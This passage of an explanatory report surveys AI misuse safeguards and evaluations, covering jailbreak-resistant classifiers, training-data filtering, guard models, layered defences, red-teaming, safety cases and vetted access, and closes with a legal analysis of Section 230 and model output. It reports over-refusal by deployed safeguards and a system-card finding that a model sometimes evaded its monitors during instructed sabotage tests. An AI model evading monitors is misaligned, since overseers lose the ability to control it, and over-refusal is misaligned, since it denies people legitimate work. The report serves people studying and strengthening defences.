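| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well established, but the final gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the older pair's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

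In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no such attack exists. The paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the version with small and large classifiers, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the older pair of classifiers refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of the improvement. Even at 0.05%, the system would block 50,000 out of 100 million exchanges. The probe alone also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

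An exchange classifier may also have to read very long conversations. Splitting long texts helped the guard models in Chen and colleagues' tests, but splitting a conversation could separate an answer from the prompt that explains it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most durable safeguard so far for open-weight models, which people can run without classifiers or probes.

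In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts on biology relevant to weapons. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict filter kept only documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main collection. A milder version used a small classifier to put back ordinary biology texts in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

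The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general knowledge and common sense did not measurably decline.

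The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text across 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted this training, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful topics.

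This is why filtering suits open-weight models. Removing refusals from a normal model exposes knowledge it already has, but an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject. That takes little computing, about 17 hours on two high-end processors for each attack, but collecting the material is harder. The research datasets and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

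However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied by a user or a search tool. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. If so, filtering would do little to stop a model from making false accusations, which require no specialist knowledge.

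The loss of capability mainly affects people with a legitimate interest in the removed subject. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses will probably be less useful to vaccine researchers. A company that runs its own model could give trusted users the missing documents, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control who supplies them.

Filtering training data more precisely can reduce the damage to a model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This suppressed medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. Token filtering also worked better in larger models. In the largest, the loss of medical ability was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in training compute.

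Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of this leading open-weight model before releasing it in October 2026. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled. But the released model is still far more capable of hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved only 33.3%.

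Despite the cuts, the model is still a strong programmer, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This may also explain why the cuts had a modest effect, since exploiting software draws on the same skills as writing it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. So it was not filtered from the start, unlike the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and further training might recover some of the lost skill. An attacker could also choose another open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the same tasks, according to Moonshot.

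### Guard models that reason before deciding

Many guard models label a text immediately, which works poorly when a prompt has both a harmless and a harmful reading. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, from July 2026, introduces ARBITER, a guard that writes the strongest case that the prompt is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, then compares them before giving a label. If the label is "unsafe", ARBITER also lists the words in the prompt that support the decision, which could help a human reviewer check it.

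ARBITER learns from reasoning written by its own base model, Llama-3.1-8B, so it does not need a larger model as a teacher. Ordinary training averages the error over all tokens, so if the reasoning takes 300 tokens and the label takes one, the label contributes only about 0.3% of the total. ARBITER's training corrects this imbalance by averaging the error separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output, then adding the averages with chosen weights.

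The table shows F1 scores for guards trained on a collection called AEGIS 2.0 and tested on that collection and two others.

| Training method | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reasoning, ordinary training | 83.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| One line of reasoning, ordinary training | 83.6 | 79.8 | 58.7 |
| One line of reasoning, separate averages | 86.8 | 83.3 | 70.4 |
| Two readings, ordinary training | 77.8 | 81.6 | 68.6 |
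| Two readings, separate averages (ARBITER) | 87.1 | 84.4 | 71.9 |

With ordinary training, reasoning made the guard worse. Most of the improvement seems to come from the separate averages, and considering two readings instead of one added only 0.3 to 1.4 points here. The second reading helped more in guards trained on ToxicChat, where it raised the score on AEGIS 2.0 from 75.8 to 80.1. But among guards trained on WildGuardMix, the one without reasoning outscored ARBITER on ToxicChat, 71.9 to 68.8. No test combined separate averages with a guard that did not reason, so the benefit of the reasoning itself is uncertain.

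Reasoning adds a delay because the guard has to write two arguments and a comparison before the main model can safely begin its answer. These tests cover only prompts, so a deployer would still need something to check the output.

### Guard models that read the policy each time

A guard trained on a fixed set of rules needs retraining when the rules change. Policy-reading guards avoid this by taking the written policy as input along with the text to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, the model that held up best in Chen and colleagues' tests on long texts, works this way. The approach suits deployers with unusual rules. For example, a shop could add to its policy a rule against late refunds, like the one implied in Young's test.

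A classifier that reads a written policy and reasons about it needs more computing for every check, and it may be less reliable than one trained for the task. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier, using a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than Claude did with any of these prompts, while adding fewer refusals and less computing. The trained classifiers ran on a smaller model, which explains at least part of the difference in computing. Newer models probably follow written policies better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

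The ease of editing a policy also creates a risk, because a small change in wording can affect how the guard classifies many texts, including some the deployer didn't consider. The guard's earlier recall and false positive rate may no longer apply, so the deployer would need to measure both again after each significant change.

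## How should a whole system be layered, tested and maintained?

A guard that reads a written policy can enforce only what the policy covers, so somebody has to write good rules first. The company then has to combine its guardrails so that one catches what another misses, test them against people trying to get past them, and fix them when someone does. Dong, Mu and colleagues argue in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) that this calls for the kind of process engineers use for software in cars and aircraft, from a precise specification to testing and maintenance.

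### Turning rules into requirements

A usage policy typically lists what users may not do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recommends in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers turn each rule into a requirement for their safeguards. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also state which attackers it expects and what it assumes about them. A policy alone, such as xAI's on sexualising children, does not specify what a filter has to catch or how often it may miss.

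Requirements can conflict. Dong and colleagues give the example of a ban on discussing guns and crime, which would prevent a crime-prevention chatbot from doing its job. In the photo app, the blunt rule against more revealing clothes would shut out swimwear shops. The toolkits that Dong and colleagues reviewed apply each rule independently, and it is unclear whether they can handle such conflicts. If nobody resolves the conflicts in advance, the strictest filter will usually determine what is blocked. The app's owner could instead make the clothing ban the default and exempt shops that have proved their identity and their models' consent.

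Some requirements are precise enough for ordinary code to enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails and contrasts them with trained guardrails, which make violations less likely but cannot rule them out. Code can refuse every bank transfer above a set sum, however persuasive the prompt, but it cannot recognise a humiliating picture. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest using trained filters for common cases, where training examples are plentiful, and explicit rules for rare ones.

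### Layers that fail differently

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests several independent and overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails, others still work. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model because each layer, like a slice of cheese, has holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the layers line up. Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), applied the model to AI agents in a design with several layers of guardrails.

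Layers help less when they fail on the same attacks. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. Now suppose each layer still misses 10%, but 5% of all attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, such as a language none of them handles well. Those attacks always get through. If the layers fail independently on the rest, about another 0.01% get through, so the total is about 5%, or 50 times as many as before.

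| System | Attacks that get through |
|---|---:|
| Three layers, independent failures | 0.1% |
| Three layers, shared weakness | 5.01% |
| Fourth layer with the same weakness | 5.00% |
| Fourth layer without it, missing 10% independently | 0.50% |

A fourth layer would stop nine tenths of the remaining attacks if it lacked the weakness the other layers share, but almost none if it had the same weakness. The 5% success rate also applies only to a fixed set of attacks. Once attackers discover the shared weakness, most of their attempts will probably use it, and far more than 5% will succeed.

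False alarms also add up. If each of three filters independently blocks 1% of harmless requests, the system blocks about 3%.

Two filters trained on the same examples probably share many weaknesses, even if one checks prompts and the other checks answers. A probe and a classifier, as in Cunningham and colleagues' final system, seem to share fewer. Account monitoring and identity checks differ even more from a text filter because they use information from outside the exchange.

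Companies already combine many of these measures. But according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), these combinations rarely guarantee safety, and the evidence that they work comes mainly from tests.

### Watching actions and accounts

Output checks can catch harmful answers to harmless-looking requests. When a model works as an agent, its output includes actions, which may do damage before anyone reads the output. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, but for companies that reach the model through their own software, the task stops.

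The monitoring layer is not fully independent of the model it watches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the company told Astra to evade its monitors during certain sabotage tasks, and the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions when nobody had told it to.

Monitoring accounts across conversations can catch the piecemeal requests that Glukhov and colleagues described. For Astra, OpenAI used more context from other conversations when monitoring high-risk users. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of risky hacking requests from those accounts, so users with a suspicious history get a narrower service than others.

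### Repairing weaknesses quickly

Even a well-tested system needs repairs. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. SecurityWeek reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Yet a jailbreak technique soon prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it provides little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

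A repair can also undo an earlier one, especially when it involves retraining. OpenAI therefore runs regression tests, which retry old jailbreaks on each new version. It also has a team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

A fixed set of test prompts shows how a system handles attacks that already exist. Real attackers can study a defence and change their approach after each refusal, so a developer also needs to test with adaptive attacks. Dong and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, note that many published defences withstood the attacks in their own tests but failed against stronger ones. The test prompts should also be new to the system, because Young found that guards can do much worse on unseen prompts than on public ones.

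OpenAI used both fixed and adaptive tests on Astra. The fixed set in the OpenAI system card contains prompts written by automated attackers, and half of the prompts come from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data. In the adaptive test, attackers respond to the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. If an attacker has 100 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is a much harder standard than an average.

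Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If these prompts come from the fixed set, the comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to defeat its older models, which were therefore bound to do badly. The adaptive test is better evidence because its attackers were quite different from those used in training, and Astra improved on earlier models there too.

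Both jailbreak tests left out the filters OpenAI uses in its products, so they measured only one layer. A company also needs to test the whole system, because the connections between layers can fail, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' prototype.

### How long experts need to break in

The time an expert needs to defeat a system's safeguards is a rough measure of their combined strength. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

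Much of that difference may be due to maintenance. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness that still worked, whereas the 7-hour attack required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop one. But once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, a novice can copy it without repeating the work.

In April 2026, the Institute also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. Developing a universal jailbreak took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version.

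The 6-hour test and the earlier 7-hour test covered different subjects, so the shorter time is not evidence that safeguards have weakened. Each result also depends on the testers' skill and luck. Hours of expert time also don't measure the computing used. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the same team got past another system's refusals with software that sent thousands of automated prompts.

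By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some new systems, and a system that was hard to jailbreak on biological weapons was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. A company's results on weapons are therefore weak evidence of how well it prevents sexual images or false accusations.

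More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. If that is right, existing methods could make many weakly guarded systems much more robust.

### Building a safety case

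A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument: that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards control that ability, and that the model can be trusted not to use it. A safety case for misuse safeguards relies on control. The UK AI Security Institute has published an example, which it introduces in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. The case below is simpler and uses invented numbers.

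The developer begins with a claim that could turn out to be wrong, for instance that its chatbot will enable amateurs to carry out fewer than 0.1 serious attacks of a certain kind a year. It states that the claim doesn't cover people who steal the model, because stopping them takes different measures.

It then tests the model without safeguards. If the model gives amateurs no real help, the argument can end there. Suppose it does help, 2,000 amateurs a year seek that help, and 1 in 1,000 of those who get it carry out an attack they could not have managed otherwise. The unguarded model would then enable two attacks a year.

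Next, the developer lists its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute divides them into three kinds. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep attackers out entirely, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.

Red-teamers, who attack a system with the owner's permission, then try to defeat these safeguards. Suppose they need 30 hours. The developer has to estimate what share of amateurs would get past safeguards of that strength. If it is 2%, then 40 people a year would get help and would carry out an average of 0.04 attacks, so the claim holds for now.

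It might not hold after a jailbreak becomes public. The table assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year and that everyone who tries gets through until the developer fixes the problem.

| Situation | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---:|
| No safeguards | 2.00 |
| Safeguards, no public jailbreak | 0.04 |
| One public jailbreak, fixed in 3 days | 0.06 |
| One public jailbreak, fixed in a month | 0.20 |

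The system stays within the limit of 0.1 if a repair takes three days, but exceeds the limit if it takes a month. The safety case therefore needs a plan for finding and fixing new jailbreaks, and a date for retesting everything. The Institute recommends that outsiders gather or assess some of the evidence, and that developers share the final justification with them for criticism. These records could later help a company show a court that it took reasonable care.

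The weakest step is usually estimating the share of amateurs who get through from expert hours. If that share were 10% instead of 2%, the expected number of attacks would be 0.2 and the claim would fail even without a public jailbreak. Developers also measure their safeguards in different ways. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. A safety case makes such assumptions visible, so a reviewer can at least challenge them.

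### Giving vetted users more access

A security researcher and a criminal may ask for help with the same software flaw in the same words. Restricting risky functions to vetted users addresses this problem, because an identity check provides information that the prompt does not contain.

For example, Anthropic offers its current model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google also puts its most capable cybersecurity configurations behind a separate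 access tier.

Vetting reduces the number of possible attackers, but criminals can steal approved accounts, and approved employees can misuse them. The company still has to monitor approved accounts, perhaps more closely than others, because approved accounts have fewer filters.

### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

Vetting can exclude people with good reasons for access. Anthropic's offer is for organisations, so an independent researcher may find it hard to qualify. Anyone without approval has to work within the public model's limits. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, even after the August 2026 change, Anthropic still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Criminals, meanwhile, may turn to an open-weight model with no access rules. Clear criteria and a way to appeal would reduce the unfairness, but checking more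 applicants takes more staff.

Over-refusal affects many more people. Fable 5 reduces its impact by passing flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. SecurityWeek reports that at most 5% of sessions involved such a switch at launch. An unknown number of those sessions were harmless. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards "overeager". Anthropic expected fewer switches on harmless requests as testing continued, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

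It later cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, which suggests that the original filters stopped a lot of legitimate work. Starting strict and loosening later is reasonable if the company measures the false alarms and acts on them, because a company that has just released a much more capable model has little evidence about how people will misuse it.

Monitoring raises a different objection, because a company must keep some record of a user's conversations to connect them. From June 2026, Anthropic required prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the change affected organisations whose existing agreements had promised zero retention. Customers who send confidential documents then have to trust the company's controls, and the stored records may also interest governments.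 Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts".

By September, Anthropic had offered business customers an alternative. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes automated monitoring that runs in the customer's own cloud, with analysis of some data when there is "substantial evidence" of misuse. This addresses much of the concern about storage, but employees' conversations are still monitored automatically. If Anthropic no longer holds the records together, it may also find it harder to spot an attacker who spreads requests across several customers' accounts.

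## Does Section 230 protect a company from claims over what its model produces?

A company sued in the United States over a harmful answer or picture from its model can argue that it did nothing unlawful, for example because its safeguards were reasonable. It can also argue that Section 230 bars the claim regardless of its safeguards. This second argument is attractive because it can end a lawsuit before anyone examines the model. But it is unclear whether Section 230 covers words that a model composed. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this an issue of first impression, meaning one without precedent. No appeals court appears to have decided it as of December.

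### The text of the statute

The central provision of the U.S. Congress' *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996), subsection (c)(1), bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online, so two parties can both be information content providers of the same sentence.

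Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a New York case about Prodigy, an early online service whose message boards received over 60,000 posts a day. Prodigy deleted some offensive posts, and in 1995 a court held that this made it a publisher, responsible for the libels it had missed. An earlier court had cleared a rival, CompuServe, which had no opportunity to review what it carried. Companies were therefore safer if they did no moderation, and Congress wanted to remove that incentive. In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, said Congress meant to protect "the removal of user-generated content, not the creation of content".

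Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, divides the Section 230 defence into three elements, all of which the defendant must prove: it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information, and someone else provided that information.

Most chatbots probably satisfy the first element, since the definition covers any service, system or software that gives multiple users access to a server. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, see some doubt about whether it covers models that run entirely on a user's own device, as many open-weight models can. They add that a trivial online feature, such as checking the time, would probably bring such a model within the definition.

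The second element depends on what the plaintiff says the company did wrong. A claim treats a service as a publisher if it would require the service to monitor, edit or remove other people's content, which a claim about a product's design may not do. For example, a Georgia court let a case proceed against Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged fast driving. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that many chatbot suits, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, are based on design and negligence and so hardly involve Section 230.

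The third element causes most of the difficulty for generative AI, because the company's own model produced the output.

Some claims fall outside Section 230. The statute has no effect on federal criminal law, so it would not protect a company from federal prosecution over child sexual abuse material. It also does not limit intellectual property law, although the Ninth Circuit reads that exception as covering only established federal rights such as copyrights and trademarks. In the Ninth Circuit's states, a person whose face appears in a fake advertisement therefore cannot avoid Section 230 by suing under a state law against unauthorized commercial use of a person's likeness.

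Subsection (c)(2) separately protects a service from liability for restricting, in good faith, access to material it considers objectionable, or for giving others the technical means to do so. A company could rely on this provision if a user sued because its filter had blocked a harmless holiday picture. The provision would not cover a suit over a harmful picture that the filter had let through, because the plaintiff would be complaining about the picture, not about blocking.

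### When a service helps to develop unlawful content

In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (Ninth Circuit, 2003), an unknown person had posted a false dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano that included her home address and suggested she wanted sex with strangers. She received threats and left her home for months. The court held the dating site immune even though it had written the profile questionnaire, which had more than 50 multiple-choice questions, some with sexually suggestive answers. It reasoned that a service gets full protection if a third party "willingly provides the essential published content", and that no profile has any content until a user creates it.

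Five years later, in *Roommates.com*, the same court withdrew part of that reasoning. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for a room. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to select their housemate preferences from menus. It then used the answers to decide which listings each person could find. Housing groups sued under anti-discrimination laws.

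The court had to decide what it means to "develop" content. A very broad reading would remove the protection, because even a search engine would count as developing what it displays, while a very narrow reading would give the words "in part" no effect. The court chose a test now known as material contribution, under which a service develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Roommates.com therefore had no immunity for its questions, the answers it required or a search tool that used those answers. It did have immunity for an open text box in which some users had written discriminatory preferences, because it had not asked for them.

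The court illustrated the test with an editor who changes a user's post. The editor remains immune after correcting the spelling or trimming the length of a post that was already libelous, but is not immune after deleting the word "not" from a statement that somebody "did not steal the artwork," because that deletion creates the libel.

The court also gave a new explanation for why the dating site in *Carafano* was immune. The prankster had supplied the whole libel, without encouragement and against the site's policies, using "neutral tools" that worked the same way for everyone. It added that courts should decide close cases in favour of immunity. Three of the eleven judges disagreed with much of the ruling and complained that it left companies with "no bright lines".

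### The case against immunity for model output

The company trained and runs the model, so the company seems responsible at least "in part" for creating the model's new sentences, and partial responsibility is enough under subsection (f)(3). Ryan argues on this basis that generative AI creates content rather than carrying it, and that this is the one distinction courts have consistently respected.

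Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that the statute would be no defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, as Reason reports. His co-author Ron Wyden, now a Democratic senator, has taken the same view. Their opinion does not bind courts, which interpret the words that Congress passed.

Supporters of this position also cite a remark by Justice Neil Gorsuch at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in a case about YouTube's recommendations. Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which would be "content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and would not be protected. However, in the full passage, which Henderson and colleagues reproduce, Gorsuch is restating a lawyer's argument and then proposes to assume that it is right. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so the remark is only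 a hint about one justice's thinking.

Section 230 immunity could also leave victims with nobody to sue. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, no human wrote the accusation, whereas the victim of a libellous post on a social network can at least sue its author. The law professor Eugene Volokh has warned that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

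### The case for immunity, and the replies

A company's lawyers could first argue that the user is the source of the output, because a chatbot produces nothing until somebody asks, just as the dating site in *Carafano* had no profiles until people filled them in. But the Ninth Circuit later called that part of *Carafano* too broad. A user who asks who someone is hasn't supplied the false accusation in the answer. The argument is much stronger when the user supplied the harmful claim and the model only repeated it.

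The lawyers could also point to the people whose writing went into the training data, or to the web pages a chatbot retrieved before answering, as the providers of the output. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other people's pages, and some models reproduce passages from their training data. Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, but by early 2026 she was describing AI companies as "at least partial 'creators'" of what their chatbots produce, which would put them outside the statute's protection. It would also be odd to treat the people who wrote the training data as the providers of a false claim that none of them made.

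A third argument is that a model is a neutral tool because it turns every user's request into text in the same way. If the company also trained the model to refuse defamatory requests, libel is against its policies, as it was in *Carafano*, and it is harder to say that the company encouraged the user. But the tools in *Carafano* only displayed what the prankster had entered. A tool that writes the libel contributes to it, even if it treats all users alike.

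The statute's definitions offer some further support for protection. Subsection (f)(4) lists software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "translate" it among the services that may qualify, and summarising a document is arguably a way of digesting it. But this list helps define who can use the defence. A company that qualifies must still show that someone else provided the information.

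The case against immunity is stronger for text that a model composes itself. The best argument for immunity concerns outputs in which the unlawful part came from someone else, where the material contribution test may well favour the company. In Reason, Miers suggests that Congress will eventually need to write a new kind of immunity for outputs with such mixed authorship.

### Why the answer may depend on the system

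Henderson and colleagues expect courts to treat different kinds of system differently. They describe a range from search engines, which mostly retrieve text, to models that mostly create it.

A system that can answer only with exact quotations is at the retrieval end, and it resembles the search results that courts have already protected. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a federal appeals court held Google immune for the short extracts that it automatically displays under each link. But a quotation can still mislead, and Henderson and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things not to do. Every word comes from the website, but the system has reversed the meaning, and that reversal could injure somebody. They think courts would be less willing to grant immunity in such a case.

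Systems that retrieve several pages and write an answer based on them, as many chatbots with web search do, fall in the middle. Their answers also resemble search results, but can include claims that appear in none of the pages. Henderson and colleagues point out that a citation may make matters worse, since an invented claim looks more credible beside a link to a reputable source.

A model that answers from its training alone is at the creative end of the spectrum, and the company behind it seems unlikely to receive immunity in many cases. An exception may arise when the model reuses examples or facts from the user's prompt, and how much it copied could affect the result.

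The same chatbot can work in all of these ways within one conversation. A court would therefore have to ask where the harmful statement came from, and the outcome may depend on the company's records of prompts and retrieved pages. Henderson and colleagues also urge courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage.

### Two rulings on the same day

Two cases about fraudulent advertisements on Meta's Facebook and Instagram provide the most direct evidence of how judges might apply these ideas. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco decided both on 24 March 2026. In each case, scammers had used the names and faces of financial experts to draw people into groups on WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, where they promoted shares in small Chinese companies. The scammers pushed up the price and then sold, leaving the other buyers with nearly worthless shares.

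| | *Bouck v. Meta* | *Suddeth v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Investors who lost money | Financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated |
| What Meta's software allegedly did | Wrote and illustrated parts of the advertisements | Spread finished advertisements to likely victims |
| Ruling on Section 230 | Did not justify dismissal at this stage | Barred most of the claims |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the *Bouck* decision. The investors described three Meta advertising tools. One chose the images and layout that Meta predicted would perform best, another combined an advertiser's pictures, videos and text in new ways, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text. According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to produce at least 86 variations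 of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst.

Seeborg relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool produced several, and in one it added a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system" for people living from one pay cheque to the next. Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced such language without a scammer's idea, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". If the tool had added similar promises to the advertisements in the case, Meta had helped to create the false statements that made them illegal.

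Meta also argued that it had not known about the fraud because it relied heavily on automated review. Seeborg was not persuaded, since Meta had chosen to use software for the review and the advertisements were, in his view, obviously absurd. If other courts agree, a company could be held to know what its filters have scanned, even if no employee has seen it. A post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticises this part of the ruling as superficial. The ruling barely discusses the hard question of when a program's processing counts as a company's knowledge.

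In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2026), the plaintiffs argued that Meta's targeting software had developed scammers' advertisements by making them more visible and effective, though they did not allege that Meta had helped write anything. Judge Seeborg called this argument "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He reasoned that the scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' faces and invent their endorsements, and that Meta's tools were neutral about content. The decision followed two Ninth Circuit rulings that had protected a discussion site and the dating app Grindr from claims over features that connected their users. Seeborg dismissed the whole case, partly on other grounds, but allowed the plaintiffs to file a new complaint.

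The two results therefore differed because the plaintiffs alleged different things. The scams were nearly identical, and Meta offered the same tools to all advertisers. Lawyers for future plaintiffs will presumably look for evidence that a company's AI wrote or altered the harmful content.

When Seeborg ruled in *Bouck*, he had a precedent in *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision by the same court. Scammers had impersonated a prominent businessman to sell fake cryptocurrency investments, and he alleged that Meta's software largely determined how the advertisements looked. The judge in that case found a factual dispute about Meta's role and refused to dismiss the case. *Forrest* is harder to reconcile with the material contribution test than *Bouck*. An attractive layout may help a fraud succeed, as good targeting does, but neither makes the advertisement's statements false. In *Bouck*, the software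 had allegedly produced some of the false statements.

Neither decision established that Meta was liable. Judges assume at this early stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and nobody had yet proved that the scammers in *Bouck* used the text generator. Seeborg dismissed that case on 11 June under a 1998 federal law that bars most state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. To get around Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped make the false statements, but that argument turned their case into one about securities fraud. In July, another judge of the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

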